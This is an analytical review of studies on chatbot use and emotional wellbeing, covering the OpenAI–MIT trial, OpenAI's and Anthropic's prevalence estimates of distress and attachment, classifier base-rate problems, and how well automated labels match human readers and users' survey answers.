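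The two papers differ on whether people in the voice conditions could type. Fang and colleagues describe both conditions as restricted to voice, in a passage quoted by Forbes' *Emerging Research Reveals Psychosocial Twists About AI Chatbots And Human Minds*. According to Phang and colleagues, people in those conditions could also type, because the platform could not prevent it. They had to hold at least 10 voice conversations to count as having completed the study, so someone with 32 conversations could have typed most of them. If many people did this, the voice and text groups were less distinct, and a real difference between them would be harder to detect.

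The papers also differ on when the starting values were measured. In their first version, Fang and colleagues report that the starting values of all four outcomes were measured at the start of the study. Phang and colleagues report that those for emotional dependence and problematic use were measured at the end of week 1, which makes sense because many participants had little experience with the chatbot before then. But any dependence that formed during the first week would then be included in the starting values.

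### Voice, text and topic

The trial can support causal claims only about modality and task, because these were randomly assigned. In the first version, people in both voice conditions were less lonely and less dependent, and had less problematic use, than people in the text condition after the researchers adjusted for time spent. This advantage shrank with heavy use. Longer use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialization and more problematic use than longer use of text.

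The effects of conversation topic were also mixed. Participants given personal prompts were lonelier than those given no prompt, but they showed less emotional dependence and problematic use. These differences were no longer significant with longer use. OpenAI reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped these claims in their revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, and reported that they detected no significant effects from the experimental conditions. The MIT Media Lab project page, *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing*, lists this version without naming a journal. The revised paper should replace the March version as the source for the trial's main result.

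The earlier differences were open to doubt even before the revision. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but how long people then spend with the chatbot may depend on their condition. Among the tenth of participants who used it most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set task. Suppose an engaging voice keeps mildly lonely people talking for ten minutes a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among people who spent ten minutes a day, the talkers would then look less lonely than the typists even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

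The researchers also measured time less accurately for text than for voice. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the gap between the two messages. Otherwise they counted 15 seconds, even if the user had spent three minutes writing about a breakup. Text and voice users with the same estimated time may therefore have spent different amounts of time.

A non-significant result in this trial doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 327 people in each modality, a simple comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's scores). Adjusting for starting scores raises that chance. The trial is therefore decent evidence against large average effects over four weeks, but weak evidence against small average effects or large effects on a few people.

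The conditions changed the conversations. People given personal prompts triggered more classifiers, and so did the chatbot's replies to them. Among people with no set task, those given the engaging voice spent more of their conversations on small talk. But Fang and colleagues found no matching differences in the four outcomes.

### Time spent

In the trial's clearest association, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended with worse scores, whatever their condition. The researchers did not assign how much time participants spent. The table gives Fang and colleagues' coefficients. A positive number means that the score was higher with longer daily use, and a higher socialization score means more contact with other people.

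| Outcome | Range of the scale | Coefficient for longer daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 0.03 |
| Socialization | 0–5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 0.04 |

These coefficients are small for scales that span three to five points, but their size depends on the unit of time. A correlation is easier to interpret because it has no unit. Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.217 between total time spent and the change in socialization, so differences in time account for about 5% (0.217 squared) of the variation in that change.

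Even the heaviest users in this trial spent little time with the chatbot. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the first version, that participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and that the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the method for estimating time tended to undercount it. Still, we cannot learn much from the results about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

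Ophir and colleagues think it more likely that distressed people sought out the chatbot than that using it for a few minutes a day harmed them. They also object that the statistical model predicted each person's final score, adjusting for the initial one, instead of the change in score. They give the example of a man whose loneliness score falls from 32, the maximum, to 22. He has improved a great deal but may still be lonelier than most other participants, and they argue that the model would link his chatbot use to his high final score.

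This objection is weaker than it looks. The model can be written as

final = *a* + *b* × initial + *c* × time

Subtracting the initial score from both sides gives

final − initial = *a* + (*b* − 1) × initial + *c* × time

The coefficient for time, *c*, is the same in both. The model in effect compares the man with other people who started at 32, so his improvement counts in his favor. Phang and colleagues also used change scores, the measure the critics asked for. People who used ChatGPT longer still fared worse on socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use.

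Both papers suggest that loneliness and isolation at the start explain little about who became a heavy user, which counts against reverse causation, the possibility that lonely people were drawn to the chatbot and so used it more. According to a passage of the revised paper quoted by Forbes, people who were lonelier or less social at the start did not voluntarily spend more time with it. In the other paper, Phang and colleagues found that people who socialized less at the start used ChatGPT a little more, but the correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences in time spent.

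Events during the month, such as a breakup, could still explain the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, and adjusting for starting scores cannot remove their effect. To find out whether time spent using a chatbot does harm, researchers would have to assign some people to use one more than others, as Ophir and colleagues recommend.

The same caution applies to personality and attitudes. Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and were more socially attracted to it. Trust might lead to dependence, or people might trust the chatbot more because they already depend on it.

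### No comparison group, and many dropouts

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks and also socialized less. Because the trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, it doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused either change. A change of season, a daily routine or answering questions about one's feelings could also have shifted the scores.

The average fall in loneliness is a poor choice for the study's main takeaway because it has no comparison group. Ophir and colleagues argue for that takeaway, emphasizing the fall with the engaging voice, but the revised paper found no significant effect of that voice.

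Dropout and exclusions also make the randomized comparisons less reliable. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 1,558 (61%) are missing from the results. Some left, and the researchers excluded others who skipped a survey, missed the daily questionnaire for more than three days in a row or had fewer than 10 conversations in their assigned modality. A person in crisis might well do one of these things, so the results may leave out some of the people who were most important to observe.

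The nine final groups averaged 109 people, and the smallest had 99, which is some evidence that no condition lost far more participants than the others. But different kinds of people may have dropped out of different conditions. If lonely participants quit the neutral voice condition and sociable ones quit the engaging voice condition, for example, the groups could be similar in size but differ in how lonely their remaining members were to begin with.

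### Where the headlines went wrong

Bloomberg's March 2025 headline, "OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness", was accurate. Fortune's headline suggested that ChatGPT "might be making frequent users more lonely", which presents the association between time spent using ChatGPT and loneliness as a possible effect. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether frequent use caused anything.

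The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* made a similar mistake with the platform study. OpenAI selected those people because they already used voice heavily, and did not assign anyone to a condition. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* makes a causal claim in its title and says in its subtitle that ChatGPT may ease loneliness, although its text notes that the trial had no group without ChatGPT.

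Business Insider's warning about "the hidden cost of brainstorming with ChatGPT" seems to rest on the early result linking non-personal conversations to dependence. A causal reading was more defensible here because the researchers assigned the topics. But the result was strongest among heavy users, who had chosen how much to use the chatbot, and it did not hold in the revision.

The researchers contributed to the confusion by concluding in the first version of their paper that extended daily interactions "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes", which is a causal claim about time spent. In its summary, OpenAI more carefully described the associations with extended use as correlations that were not causal.

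### Why voice looked so different on the platform

Before the main platform study, OpenAI ran the classifiers on a separate set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers were positive 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text conversations. On its own, this comparison would suggest that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot.

In the trial, however, where researchers assigned participants to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users showed more affective cues. ChatGPT's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either voice condition. When OpenAI counted by message instead of by conversation, it reported more cues from text users than from voice users. Part of that difference may arise because people tend to put more into a typed message than into a spoken one, which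 leaves more room for a cue.

Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. This would explain why the gap disappears when researchers assign the mode instead of letting people choose it.

People may also choose between text and voice according to the occasion. A user might have ten emotional conversations in each mode, but 200 text conversations in total, because she also uses text for spreadsheets and email, and only 40 by voice. Her activation rate would then be 5% for text and 25% for voice, even though she confides in ChatGPT equally often in both. OpenAI compared conversations rather than people, so its figures fit this explanation as well as they fit voice attracting more emotional users. Following the same people across both modes would help distinguish the two explanations.

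The trial may also have understated how emotionally people normally use voice mode. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and they could not choose which of two voices they got. Many also had to discuss an assigned topic. People who feel close to a voice assistant have usually chosen it and returned to it voluntarily, so Phang and colleagues expect that assigning voices and tasks reduced affective use.

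## How common are distress and dependence in the companies' own logs?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates of how common distress and dependence are in ordinary chatbot traffic. Both found the most serious signs in well under 1% of users or conversations. The earlier OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies could not provide such estimates because they covered voice users and trial participants, not a chatbot's users as a whole.

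### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

The table shows the rates for three kinds of risk from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators, including suicidal thoughts) |
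| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

OpenAI describes these as initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. Its attachment category covers patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Some users show more than one kind of risk, so adding the three user rates would count them more than once. The share of users with at least one kind is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

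With 800 million weekly users, the rates come to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. These counts are useful for showing scale but easy to misread. Platformer describes one group as 1.2 million people developing a potentially unhealthy bond with a chatbot, but OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of such a bond in what they typed. The number of people with such a bond matches that estimate only if OpenAI happened to flag as many users wrongly as it missed.

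The rates also leave out anyone who is in trouble but doesn't mention it to ChatGPT. According to a figure cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's weekly rate for suicidal planning or intent, but the two figures aren't interchangeable, because the higher one covers a year instead of a week, thoughts instead of planning or intent, and a whole age group instead of one product's users.

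OpenAI has said that ChatGPT handles about 18 billion messages a week, from which Gizmodo calculated that 1.8 million show signs of psychosis or mania. That is about three for each of the 560,000 users, although the percentages are so heavily rounded that the real average could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5. Many of these users may therefore have been labeled from only a few messages.

Eighteen billion messages is about 22 per user. If the 1.8 million messages were spread randomly across users, they would reach about 0.22% of them, three times the share OpenAI reports. The signs are therefore concentrated in a smaller group of people. Real episodes of psychosis or mania would produce this pattern, but so would a classifier that repeatedly flags the same user by mistake, such as a novelist writing a thriller.

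These still appear to be OpenAI's latest estimates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raises the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but gives no new rates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers how well the model responds in test cases, and a higher score on those tests doesn't show whether fewer users are in distress. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers. The figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* are about time spent. For example, fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. Long sessions may be a warning sign, but they don't measure distress.

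### Anthropic's estimates for Claude

Anthropic's figures come from the study in which Sharma and colleagues rated conversations from "none" to "severe". They analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, roughly 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used Clio, a tool that has language models label conversations and summarize groups of similar ones, so researchers can study patterns without reading the transcripts.

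Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. The table gives Anthropic's approximate rates for the three conditions closest to emotional wellbeing.

| Condition | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
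| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

The vulnerability category includes bereavement, abuse, illness and financial collapse as well as mental health crises. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability contained no explicit sign of self-harm, and that most of the users seemed to have some support from other people. In about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other support seemed to have collapsed. Users with moderate or severe attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner.

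These details are less certain than the rates. A model summarized the transcripts, and a model then coded the summaries to produce the details. During development, the researchers noticed that some summaries did not faithfully reflect the transcripts. The classifiers also made mistakes. One was meant to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged many who did the opposite and had Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as high-precision estimates.

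They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that signs of vulnerability became considerably more common over that year. The researchers doubt that users' lives had become that much harder. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude improved, fewer people may have left a thumbs down for broken code, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

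Anthropic had published a much higher figure earlier in 2025, when it reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations were affective. Affective use includes people who want advice or company and are doing fine, so the rate of severe distress could be far lower.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

OpenAI's and Anthropic's attachment rates can't be compared because they use different units. OpenAI's rate is 0.15% of users or 0.03% of messages, while Anthropic's rate for severe attachment is 1 in 1,200 conversations, or about 0.08%. Attachment would seem nearly twice as common on ChatGPT if Anthropic's figure were set against OpenAI's user rate, but less than half as common if it were set against the message rate.

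Converting a share of conversations into a share of users requires knowing how the flagged conversations are spread across users. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each in a week, and 30 of the 10,000 conversations show severe vulnerability. If each of the 30 comes from a different person, 3% of users are affected, but if three people account for all 30, only 0.3% are. Anthropic's study analyzed each conversation in isolation, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

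The length of the period matters in the same way. If 0.15% of users show signs of attachment every week, the share over four weeks could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people each week, to 0.6%, if they are different people each week.

The companies also use different thresholds. At Anthropic's severe level, a user's identity is tied to the AI, which sounds more extreme than OpenAI's "potentially heightened" attachment. Including the moderate level raises Anthropic's rate to about 0.28%, well above OpenAI's user rate. For vulnerability, counting every level from mild upward gives a rate about 14 times the severe rate.

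Finally, people use the two products differently. About 40% of the Claude conversations involve software development. If none of those involved severe vulnerability, the rate among the remaining conversations would be about 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 300. So a company could lower its distress rate by attracting more programmers, without helping anyone in distress. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ substantially between companies for this reason, and because models behave differently. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 involving severe vulnerability, but this assumes that its users and their conversations resemble Claude's.

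The definition of a mental health conversation can change the measured rate even when the data and classifier stay the same. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied one classifier to 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset. They found 1,317 conversations (0.21%) in which an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, and 30,394 (4.90%) with at least some mental health content. The second rate is 23 times the first, a much larger gap than the one between OpenAI's and Anthropic's attachment rates.

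### The base-rate problem

In a hypothetical group of a million users, 0.15%, or 1,500, have a worrying attachment to a chatbot, and a classifier finds 90% of them. The table shows the results if the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, and if it wrongly flags only 0.1%.

| | 1% of others wrongly flagged | 0.1% of others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
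| Other users flagged | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of all users flagged | 1.13% | 0.23% |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

In the first case, the classifier correctly identifies 99% of untroubled users, yet seven of every eight users it flags are untroubled. Reporting the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate the prevalence more than sevenfold. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% greatly reduces the share of wrong flags, but more than two in five are still wrong.

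OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its estimates that a system with useful recall has to tolerate some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But OpenAI did not publish its precision or recall alongside the rates, or explain whether it had corrected the rates for errors.

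If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Let *p* be the true rate, *q* the flagged rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of non-cases that the classifier wrongly flags. The flagged users are the real cases it catches plus the others it flags by mistake:

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the first example, this is (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which correctly returns 0.15%.

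When a condition is rare, *q* and *f* are nearly equal, so a small error in *f* causes a large error in the estimated true rate. Suppose OpenAI's 0.15% for attachment is the share of users that its system flagged, and that recall is 90%. With no false positives, the true rate would be 0.17%. It would be 0.11% if the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, 0.06% if it wrongly flagged 0.1%, and zero if it wrongly flagged 0.15%. Above that, the formula gives a negative number, so the assumed error rate must be wrong. If the published figure is a raw flagged share, then, the false-positive rate can't be anywhere near 1%, but most of the flags could still be wrong.

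Measuring *f* precisely enough takes a lot of work. If human readers checked 10,000 users who were not attached and found that the system had flagged ten of them, the best estimate of *f* would be 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The true rate of attachment could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.11%. The error rate can also change with the users or the chatbot.

The study of public conversations has this problem even though the rate it reports is much higher. McBain and colleagues had two people read 370 conversations, with a third settling disagreements. Compared with these readers' judgments, the classifier had a recall of 87% and a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations that were not about mental health. If those error rates apply to the broad definition, the corrected figure is (4.90% − 5%) / (87% − 5%), or about −0.1%.

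Some people in the dataset may still have discussed mental health. The readers checked only 370 conversations, so the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 7%, which allows a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The confidence interval that McBain and colleagues report for the broad definition, 4.84% to 4.95%, looks far more precise because it reflects only the chance involved in sampling conversations. Their validation results also imply that the readers considered roughly one in ten of the 370 conversations to be about mental health, twice the rate under the broad definition. The readers may have used a looser idea of "mental health related" than either published definition, in which case the error rates don't apply to those definitions.

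Instead of estimating *f*, a company can estimate precision by having people check a random sample of the flagged users. The true rate is the flagged rate times precision, divided by recall. A few hundred checks give a decent estimate of precision, so this approach is much more practical for rare conditions.

Recall is still hard to measure, because someone has to find the cases the classifier missed. In the example above with a 1% false-positive rate, there are 150 missed cases among almost 989,000 unflagged users, so someone would have to read about 6,600 people's logs on average to find one. Checking users who scored just below the cutoff is quicker, but it finds only the cases the classifier almost flagged.

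### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can check the arithmetic behind these figures and question the definitions, but they cannot rerun either company's analysis on the same conversations. What else they can do depends on what each company shares.

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating levels so that others could compare chatbots. A researcher with different logs can run the same classifiers and have people check the labels to find out where the classifiers fail. This would test the method, but not the rate of 1 in 300.

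OpenAI has released less about its October estimates. Georgetown Law (2025) objects that the company didn't describe in detail how it identified the conversations, or explain which standards guided its definitions and why it left out problems such as substance abuse. The public EmoClassifiers code from the earlier study doesn't supply this information, because OpenAI wrote more detailed definitions for the newer work.

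Public datasets let anyone read the conversations and dispute the labels. They also work well for testing how much a definition matters, as McBain and colleagues did. But people whose conversations end up in a public dataset may talk about different things from people who expect privacy, so the rates may not apply to ChatGPT as a whole.

Researchers can also test alerts by creating accounts and writing messages that should trigger them. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, did this with more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT for Teens. The Indian Express reported that alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said that even accounts linked for long enough had produced no timely alerts.

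Tests like these can expose missed cases because the testers know what each account is meant to show. The tests can't measure how many real teenagers are in distress or how often the system alerts parents for no reason. Common Sense Media says the public still doesn't know what share of alerts fail to go out.

### Should companies publish regular figures?

Critics of OpenAI's October estimates mostly wanted the company to publish more of them. In a New York Times essay that also ran as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who studied Allan Brooks's log, welcomed the figures as a small step. But he said they had no historical comparison, so nobody could tell whether things had improved. He proposed regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish recurring data on other safety problems. Georgetown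 Law argues that occasional data on measures the company chooses are not enough, and calls for consistent criteria and figures that track harm over time. Platformer hoped for an update within six months or a year.

OpenAI says its tools will keep changing, so future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, though they will still help track progress. It committed to adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, but those tests don't measure how common these problems are.

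OpenAI already publishes other figures on a schedule. Its *Trust & transparency* page covers government requests for user data and child safety reports for January to June 2026, but has nothing on mental health. In a separate project, Signals, OpenAI promises quarterly updates on how people use ChatGPT, with data that anyone can download. It argues that without consistent information, isolated anecdotes can drive public debate and policymakers lack reference points. The same argument applies to distress, because much of the public discussion has centered on lawsuits and individual tragedies.

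Regular figures would also ease part of the base-rate problem. If recall (*r*) and the false-positive rate (*f*) stay constant, the change in the true rate between two periods is the change in the flagged rate divided by (*r* − *f*), or roughly by *r* when *f* is small. With 90% recall, a fall in the flagged rate from 0.15% to 0.12% would mean that the true rate had fallen by about 0.03 percentage points, even if nobody knew exactly how many of the original flags were wrong.

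This works only if the classifier and the way people talk to the chatbot stay the same, so OpenAI's warning about comparability is serious. But it is a reason to publish more detail rather than to publish less often. When a company changes its classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same week of conversations and publish both results, so that readers could see how much of a rise or fall comes from the new method.

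Shared categories would make it easier to compare companies' figures. McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three groups separately: conversations that suggest a crisis or high risk, those in which people seek help in clinical terms, and broader emotional or interpersonal conversations. Companies would still need to agree whether to count users, conversations or messages, and would need to publish error rates for each group.

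## Do the labels match human readers and users' own answers?

A classifier can label a text exactly as a careful human reader would and still be wrong about the person who wrote it. Comparing its labels with human readers' judgments tests how well it interprets text. Users' survey answers are a harder test, because matching them also depends on whether what people type reveals how they are doing.

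### Agreement with human readers

Raw agreement can look impressive for the wrong reason. If two readers each mark 5 of 100 messages as lonely, choosing them at random, they will still agree on about 90 of the 100, because both leave most messages unmarked. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

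A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Moore and colleagues tested their tool, which scores messages for 28 codes, on a sample of 560 messages. Three of the researchers judged each message without seeing the tool's label, and the tool agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. The majority labeled 34% of the messages "yes" and the tool labeled 53% "yes", so they would agree on about 49% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.566 between the tool and the majority. Among the three researchers it was 0.613, using a version of kappa for more than two readers.

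The comparison favors the tool, which appears from these figures to label messages almost as well as a person does. Taking the majority label of three readers smooths out individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single reader's label. Most of the tool's errors were false positives. It flagged 116 messages that the majority rejected and missed only 8 that the majority accepted.

Half of the sample was messages the tool had already flagged. The other half was drawn at random, which is closer to how people would use the tool. On the random half, kappa fell to 0.448 for the tool and 0.555 among the humans. The tool flagged 49 of these 280 messages, and the human majority agreed with 19 of those flags, a precision of 39%. It caught 19 of the 25 messages the majority had marked, a recall of 76%, but with so few cases the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 89%.

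Agreement with human readers varies widely between codes, so a single kappa for a whole set of classifiers is a poor guide to any one of them. Two researchers read every message flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 of 81 (85%). For violent thoughts, they confirmed 82 of 133 (62%). On whether the chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, the tool's agreement with the human majority was 0.08, barely better than guessing, while agreement among the humans was 0.45.

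Anthropic checked the severity ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study differently, by counting how many fell within one level of the human judgment, and 95% did. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels. A program that answered "mild" every time would fail the test only on the severe cases.

Most conversations also belong at the lowest level. At the rates Anthropic published, a program that always answered "none" would be within one level for about 98% of ordinary conversations on vulnerability and 99.7% on attachment. The 95% figure means more if the test sample contained many serious cases. With equal numbers at all four levels, always answering "mild" would be within one level only 75% of the time. Even then, confusing mild with moderate changes who counts as a case. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and subtracts chance agreement, would be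 more informative.

The evidence is weaker for EmoClassifiersV1, the set of 25 classifiers used in the 2025 studies. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a "small set of internal conversation examples" and published no kappa, precision or recall for any of them. Nobody read the conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users, so the labels on those conversations could not be checked. The trial's participants had consented to close analysis of what they wrote, so the researchers could have compared the labels on their conversations with a few hundred human judgments to find out which classifiers were reliable.

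Some labels match human readers' judgments much better. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented or borrowed characters. One model summarized each chat session, and GPT-4o then sorted the summaries by type of use, such as companionship or entertainment. Three human readers agreed with 93% of these classifications on average, and their kappa with one another was 0.84.

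The task was easier than Moore and colleagues', because telling companionship from homework help takes less judgment than deciding whether a belief is delusional. The method also made agreement with the model more likely. Readers judged whether the model's answer was accurate, and people who have seen an answer tend to find it reasonable, whereas Moore and colleagues' readers had to reach their own answers first.

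### Getting the same label twice

Before checking whether a label is right, we can check whether the classifier gives it consistently. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same text can get different labels on different runs. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) measured this by running three models four times each on the same 552 segments from 15 calls to a Polish call center. The models received both the audio and a transcript, and rated the segments on more than 200 measures, including the speaker's emotion, engagement and style.

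The main statistic was the intraclass correlation. It is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between segments, and close to 0 when nearly all of it comes from the model scoring the same segment differently from run to run. The researchers called 0.75 good and 0.90 excellent. The table shows the average single-run correlation for three groups of measures.

| Measures | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio |
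|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Personal style and preferences | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Only 31 of 213 measures met the study's criteria. Emotion was among the least stable groups of measures for both Gemini models. The newer model was slightly less stable than the older one on emotion but much more stable on engagement, so a company that upgrades the model behind its classifier can't assume that every label will become more reliable.

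Instability also limits how strongly a label can correlate with any other measure. A label with a reliability of 0.50 cannot be expected to correlate above about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50) with even a perfect measure of the user's state. Averaging repeated runs helps because random changes cancel out. With four runs, the average reliability of the emotion measures rose to 0.70 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the same reason, a label that is too erratic to guide a response to one caller can still be useful for comparing thousands of calls.

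These numbers may not carry over to chatbot logs. The segments averaged less than six seconds, which gives a model little evidence, and customer service calls may contain little strong emotion. When segments are much alike, even small differences between runs produce a low intraclass correlation. But the test costs little to run and needs no human readers, so any company could use it on its own classifiers.

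It would be especially useful for a tool like Moore and colleagues', which ran at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, so some of the tool's disagreement with the human readers may have been due to chance. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation but doesn't make the answers more accurate.

### Survey answers in the 2025 studies

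In OpenAI's platform study, roughly 400 people had both survey answers and labeled conversations. Those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger more classifiers, both the top-level ones and the sub-classifiers for affection, talk of ChatGPT as if it were human, and requests for support. Phang and colleagues also report that ChatGPT tended to use more pet names and relationship titles with people who described it in intimate terms.

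Users' own accounts of their relationship with ChatGPT agree with the automated reading of their transcripts, which is good evidence that the classifiers detect something real about how people use it. This agreement is weaker evidence about wellbeing, which the survey barely covered. Its 11 questions were about matters such as whether people enjoyed casual conversation with ChatGPT, would be upset to lose access to it, or told it things they wouldn't tell others. The survey included no loneliness or depression scale, and someone can call ChatGPT a friend and be content.

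Phang and colleagues describe affective cues as potentially useful signals of wellbeing outcomes, while granting that the picture is complicated. The survey supports only the narrower claim that the cues match people's attitudes to ChatGPT. They report no correlation coefficient for that match, and the respondents were volunteers who made up less than 7% of the roughly 6,000 English-speaking heavy users.

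The trial allowed a more direct test, because its participants had completed the standard scales. People who were lonelier at the start later showed more affective cues in their conversations, and people who socialized more showed fewer. The labels therefore carry some information about a state measured outside the log. But Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use.

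This is a problem for the V1 classifier named "Potentially Dependent". A measure of dependence should track scores on a dependence scale more closely than scores for something else. The trial's results for the classifiers as a group look more like the reverse, because the cues tracked loneliness but not dependence.

Factors other than a faulty classifier could explain this result. Many participants had little experience with voice mode and may have had low dependence scores, which would leave few dependent people to detect. The first dependence scores also come from the end of the first week, when participants had had little time to form attachments. Finally, the classifier is meant to detect emotional reliance, while the scale measures craving, and a person may seek comfort from ChatGPT every evening without craving it.

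The heaviest users in the trial triggered more classifiers and ended the month with higher dependence scores, but heavy use could lead to both, so this doesn't show that the label identifies the dependent people among them. Until someone shows that the label predicts dependence scores, it is safer to read it as "language that suggests reliance". Readers of a dashboard that reports 2% of users as "potentially dependent" may draw a conclusion about those people that nobody has tested.

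### Depression scores and 187,093 conversations

The most thorough comparison so far is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, an online research platform. The participants donated their ChatGPT histories, 187,093 conversations in all, and completed the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. The histories reflect ordinary use with no assigned topics, and half of the participants had been active for 13 months or more.

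The researchers compared the 195 people who scored at or above the cutoff of 10 with the 571 who scored lower. GPT-4o mini labeled the conversations for topics such as loneliness and problems with other people. The table shows each group's average and, in the last column, the gap in standard deviations, so that the rows can be compared.

| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Gap in standard deviations |
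|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% | 0.36 |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 |
| Conversations about interpersonal problems | 2.2% | 4.4% | 0.37 |
| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 |
| First-person singular pronouns per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 | 0.29 |
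| Absolutist words per 1,000 words | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.22 |

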